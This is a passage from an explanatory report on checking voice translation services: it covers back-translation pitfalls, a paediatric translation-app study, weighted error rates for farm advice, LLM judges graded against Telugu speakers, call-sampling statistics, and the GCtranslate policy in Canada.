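Restating the question inside the answer can also expose translation errors, because the model writes the restatement after the inbound translation. This adds only a few words and no extra turn. The service could also ask "Is this about barley?" before answering, which takes longer but stops the wrong advice before the caller hears it. A yes or no should also be easier to recognise than a repeated crop name. To save time, a developer could have the service ask only about details that change the advice, such as the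 crop, the chemical or a child's age.

A quality estimation warning is weaker than it looks in a voice service, because the scoring model compares a translation only with the text that went into the translator. When the recogniser wrote *machchharon* for mushrooms and the translator wrote "mosquitoes", the translation was accurate and would probably have scored well.

### When a back-translation misleads

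Back-translation checks both recognition and translation, but it adds a second translation, which can hide an error or introduce one.

| Original | Translation | Back-translation | Looks | Is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi question about an *āshā* (health worker) | "hope" | *āshā* | Right | Wrong |
| English "paper" (a research article) | German *Papier* (the material) | "paper" | Right | Wrong |
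| English "pesticide" | Hindi *davā* | "medicine" | Wrong | Right |

In the first two rows, the translator picked the wrong meaning of a word, and translating back restored the original because the starting language uses the same word for both meanings. Literal translations are especially likely to return to the original wording this way. In the last row, the Hindi is correct, but *davā* has two meanings and the back-translation used the other one.

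A check is useful if it leads people to use good translations and reject bad ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A warning on every answer would flag every error, but people would either reject good answers or learn to ignore the warning.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two of these checks in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, with physicians deciding whether to give patients machine-translated discharge instructions from the emergency department. Quality estimation helped the physicians rely on the translations more appropriately, but back-translation helped them find more of the clinically harmful errors, which quality estimation often missed. This is probably because one reversed instruction in an otherwise fluent text barely changes a quality score, while a doctor who reads the English back-translation will probably notice it.

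Two other experiments tested people without medical training. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), Ki, Duh and Carpuat asked people who could not read a translation whether they would share it, first without help and then with it. Their decisions improved significantly when they were given a language model's explanation, a back-translation, or a table comparing answers to questions about the text. The table helped most, while highlighting suspected errors made no significant improvement. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues had people write English text for translation into Czech and Estonian. Seeing back-translations made the writers more confident but did not improve the final translations. Back-translation may therefore help people more in deciding whether to trust a translation than in improving it.

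The participants in all three studies could read the original text and compare versions at their own pace. Someone on the phone has to remember the question while listening to a second version, and may miss a small change.

### When both speakers watch the transcript

In hospitals, a doctor and a parent sharing a translation app can each check their own words on the screen. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in early 2023 with Google Translate's conversation mode. A professional interpreter played the parent of a child with a fever and a respiratory infection, and a clinician played an English-speaking doctor. The app displayed each speaker's words as text before it spoke the translation. If the speakers saw a mistake in the text, they stopped the app and repeated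 the sentence, up to twice.

The consultation had 109 passages, and the researchers ran it once in each of five languages. The table shows the number of passages that the app misinterpreted at first.

| Language | Misinterpreted | Noticed and corrected | Noticed but not corrected | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| French | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Urdu | 22 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
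| Arabic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mandarin | 17 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 89 | 39 | 16 | 34 |

The speakers noticed every misinterpretation caused by a misrecognised word, such as "little one" transcribed as "Italy won". Checking the transcript raised the share of correct passages from 76% to 94% in Spanish, where misrecognition caused most of the errors. In Mandarin it raised the share by less than three percentage points, because most errors happened in translation.

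The other 34 misinterpretations had a correct transcript. In Spanish, most of these came from *si*, which the app took as "if" when it meant "yes", or the reverse. A French sentence meaning that a child was very congested became "he is really pissed off". An Urdu-speaking parent said the child would normally have had two or three more wet nappies, and the doctor heard a number between one and 2,000. In Arabic, Urdu and Mandarin, the app translated a congested nose as a traffic jam.

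The speakers were less likely to notice errors in medical language, where a mistake could do the most harm. They noticed 40 of the 57 misinterpretations in passages of everyday language, but only 13 of the 29 in passages with medical terms.

Real families would probably notice fewer errors than these participants. Both speakers knew both languages and worked in health care, and they learned to speak more clearly as the test went on. Each test also took about three hours, far longer than a doctor has. Google has updated its translator since 2023, which should have reduced the errors but would not make the remaining ones visible in the transcript.

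The check also leaves out people who cannot read, including young patients and many adults with little schooling. Brandenberger and colleagues add neurodivergent people and speakers of minority dialects, since the app worked best with standard pronunciation. Dialect speakers and people with little education may therefore face more errors and be less able to spot them. In a language without a standard spelling, such as Gikuyu, even a fluent reader may not know whether an odd-looking word is a mistake.

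With a voice assistant, the caller can still check the transcript of the question, but no doctor is there to notice if the English translation makes no sense.

### Giving important words more weight

Operators can measure errors that callers miss by comparing a sample of transcripts with transcripts made by people. The usual measure, the word error rate, gives every word equal weight. *SpeechIQ* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who says "I feel pain in the lower back". One recogniser writes "I feel like pain in the back" and another "I feel painting in the world back". Both make two errors in seven words, a rate of 29%, but only the first transcript could guide a doctor.

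Digital Green's answer is a weighted rate, which Chandrashekar and colleagues call the Agriculture Weighted Word Error Rate (AWWER):

AWWER = total weight of the wrong words / total weight of the words spoken

Words for crops, pests and farming practices have a weight of 4, words for soil, weather and timing 3, words for quantities and places 2, and all other words 1. If every word had a weight of 1, the result would be the ordinary word error rate.

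Suppose a farmer asks "Should I spray my wheat today?" The words "spray" and "wheat" count 4 each, "today" counts 3, and the other three words count 1 each, for a total of 14.

| Transcript | Words wrong | Word error rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we spray the wheat today? | "I", "my" | 2/6 = 33% | 2/14 = 14% |
| Should I spray my village today? | "wheat" | 1/6 = 17% | 4/14 = 29% |

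The transcript that loses the crop's name scores better on the ordinary error rate but worse on the weighted one. Speech recognisers do make this mistake in Hindi, sometimes transcribing *gehūn* (wheat) as *gaon* (village).

The weighting changed the ranking of the ten systems in the Hindi benchmark. The table shows the five with the lowest weighted rates. For the three marked with an asterisk, the scores count only the main speaker's words.

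| Recogniser | Word error rate | Rank | Weighted rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 18.5% | 3 | 13.3% | 1 |
| Vaani | 16.6% | 2 | 14.4% | 2 |
| Azure* | 25.6% | 4 | 19.4% | 3 |
| Google Chirp 3* | 30.0% | 6 | 22.7% | 4 |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 16.2% | 1 | 24.5% | 5 |

Google Speech-to-Text drops from first on the ordinary error rate to fifth on the weighted one. Comparing it with Gemini is not quite fair, because selecting the main speaker removed most of Gemini's errors. Vaani, a model from an Indian speech-data project, is a fairer comparison because it did not benefit from this step. Google and Vaani differ by less than half a point on the ordinary rate but by ten points on the weighted one, so Google's errors must fall much more often on farming words than Vaani's do.

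A system with a good weighted score in one language may not have one in another. Sarvam AI's weighted rate was 14 points lower than its ordinary rate in Telugu but 7.5 points higher in Odia.

Chandrashekar and colleagues set the weights by their own judgment and acknowledge that different ones could change the ranking. Some of the choices look doubtful for an advice service. A misheard quantity has half the weight of a misheard crop, although a wrong dose can kill the plants. A word outside the farming list has a weight of 1, so losing "not" would probably add no more to the error score than losing "the". If the recogniser replaces one Hindi word for maize with another, that harmless change could get the full weight of 4. An operator could fix some of these problems by raising the weight of doses and negations and by listing synonyms.

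Any measure of this kind also depends on the human transcript. In an audit of 825 FarmerChat clips, Singh and colleagues found 183 where the annotator had written a word's standard spelling beside what the farmer said. Annotators who know farming tend to hear the word the farmer meant. Without instructions to write down both forms, they may write only the intended word, and a recogniser that faithfully transcribed the farmer's pronunciation would then lose points. Singh and colleagues therefore had annotators record what each speaker said, with times and a label for the person asking the question.

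### Scoring a transcript by the answer it leads to

An operator can test more directly whether the transcript changes the answer by having a model answer the same questions from the correct text and from the transcript, then counting the answers that differ, as in the earlier test on political speeches. This needs no list of important words, because a word matters if losing it changes the answer. The model should also answer each question twice from the correct text, since language models vary from run to run and some differences will not come from the recogniser.

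Wan and colleagues combine three scores into one, scaled like a human IQ test. The first is the word error rate. For the second, a language model sums up the setting and content of each recording in one word, once from the correct text and once from the transcript. The researchers compare the model's internal values at that point in each case to measure how similar the two interpretations are. For the third, the system answers three multiple-choice questions about each recording.

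Word error rate and similarity of interpretation can rank systems very differently. On 800 recordings of business meetings, parliamentary speeches and medical speech, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest word error rate of the ten systems charted (20.9%) but also the highest similarity of interpretation (95.3%). ESPnet, an open recogniser, had a lower word error rate (14.7%) but the second-lowest similarity of interpretation (91.6%). An operator who looked only at word error rate would rank last the system that best preserved the gist.

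A one-word summary is too coarse for an advice service, though. "Farming" fits a question about 5 kilograms of fertiliser and one about 50 equally well. Multiple-choice questions can cover such details if someone writes them to test the risky words. They can also help find mistakes in the human transcript, because a question that almost every system gets wrong often points to one.

### Why the choice of judge matters in Telugu

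Most answer-based measures need a grader, and operators usually use a language model. Akkiraju and colleagues tested Gemini and three open models as judges, comparing their scores with the Telugu speakers' ratings on the quiz's scale from 1 to 5. About 95% of each model's differences from the human ratings fall within the range in the last column.

| Judge | Correlation with people | Average difference | Range of differences |
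|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | −0.28 | −1.28 to +0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | +0.34 | −1.15 to +1.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | −0.07 | −1.57 to +1.43 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | +0.31 | −2.31 to +2.93 |

Gemma 3 27B gave the grades closest to people's on average, but its grade for any one answer could be a point and a half too high or too low, which is enough to make a correct answer look mediocre. Even Gemini is more useful for comparing two versions of a service over hundreds of questions than for deciding whether a particular farmer got good advice.

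Akkiraju and colleagues then had Gemma 3 12B regrade all 2,001 answers that Gemini had given and graded in their quiz. Gemma lowered 46% of the scores, raised 21% and left 33% unchanged. For example, the reference answer for World Meteorological Day spelled out "March twenty-three" in Telugu words, while Gemini's answer gave the number 23. Gemini scored this answer 5 and Gemma scored it 1.

Subtracting a fixed amount from each judge's scores would not solve this. Gemma 3 12B rated a mix of answers from strong and weak models more generously than people did, but it usually rated Gemini's answers more harshly than Gemini did. It probably gives weak answers too much credit and penalises good ones that are worded differently from the reference, which would make a good service and a poor one look more alike. Part of the gap between Gemma's and Gemini's scores may also come from Gemini being lenient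 with its own answers.

Simple word matching did much worse. When asked which Indian regions cyclones often hit, Gemini named four states on the east coast. The reference answer was "the East coastal regions", so both word-overlap measures scored Gemini's answer zero.

Human raters also disagree. The researchers dropped 20 answers on which the Telugu speakers' ratings ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top, and some of the raters had co-written the paper. But a small panel like this is the only way to find out whether a judge works in a given language. For languages with less text than Telugu, an operator should expect larger errors from the judge until a test shows otherwise.

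### How many calls a person has to check

Automatic measures cannot replace a person who speaks the language listening to recordings and following each one through to the spoken answer. The recordings have to be chosen at random rather than taken from complaints, because callers complain only when they notice something wrong.

A small sample can reveal common errors but provides little information about rare ones. If a checker finds no dangerous errors in 300 random calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, since a service with that rate would produce no dangerous errors in 300 calls about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One percent of FarmerChat's more than 10 million questions would be over 100,000. An operator can find more errors with the same amount of checking by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as calls with several speakers or questions about doses,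 as long as the overall rate is then weighted to match the actual mix of calls.

### When the law or the risk calls for a person

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under it requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule's definition of machine translation includes text-based tools that take or produce audio, so it probably covers a hospital's voice assistant. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but not the review requirement.

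Most medical advice meets at least one of the three conditions. Since nobody can review each answer during a call, a hospital could have translators approve common answers and warnings in advance, and could transfer other questions to an interpreter.

Canada has no equivalent general right. Brandenberger and colleagues explain that its Charter of Rights guarantees an interpreter in legal proceedings but not in health care. Doctors still need informed consent, which patients can give only after they understand the explanation and have a chance to ask about it. Doctors also risk a malpractice claim if they rely on a poorly tested tool. The researchers suggest using an app to start treatment when a patient arrives at night and bringing in an interpreter before the patient goes home.

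### What Canada publishes about GCtranslate

Canada's federal government is a rare public example of an operator with rules for checking translations. Its Translation Bureau built GCtranslate, which translates written text between English and French for public servants. GCtranslate should be much easier to check than a farm advice line because it involves no speech and both languages have plenty of training text.

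The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's May 2026 *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes the tool the default for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review high-impact texts, such as those for the public or for ministers. The notice strongly recommends reviewing all other texts but does not require it.

The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* recommends that a professional translator review a text, or translate it from scratch, if an error could harm someone's reputation, misinform people, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger health or safety, or violate language rights. Nearly every question to a health or farming service would meet at least one of these criteria.

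Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) tells staff that careful review remains essential. But an employee who reads only one of the languages can't compare the two versions, much like a caller who can't read the English.

The monitoring mostly tracks use. Departments must confirm within 90 days of getting the tool that they have implemented it, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat will reassess the policy within two years. The Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* reports that 69 organisations could use GCtranslate by 30 June 2026 and that it had translated about 380 million words, but gives no error rate. In the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh, a senior director at the department, also describes the pilot's success in terms of words translated and staff adoption.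 Toh says the team had no time to go through all the usual approval steps.

Translators assess GCtranslate's output, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), and the developers plan to retrain the tool periodically. But in November 2026, six months after the wider roll-out began, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number of translation errors. The tool has translated hundreds of millions of words, so without a published error rate, the public can't tell whether that number is high.

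The number of people who could check the output may also shrink. The bureau's professionals translated about 253 million words in the year to March 2026, so they could not review everything GCtranslate produces. Morrison (2026) reports in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* that the bureau plans to cut 339 jobs over five years by not replacing people who leave.

During the reviews that the policy already requires, translators could record how often they have to correct a serious error. The bureau could then publish that rate, which is currently missing, for each direction of translation and each type of text. A voice service whose staff check a random sample of calls could do the same for each language it offers.
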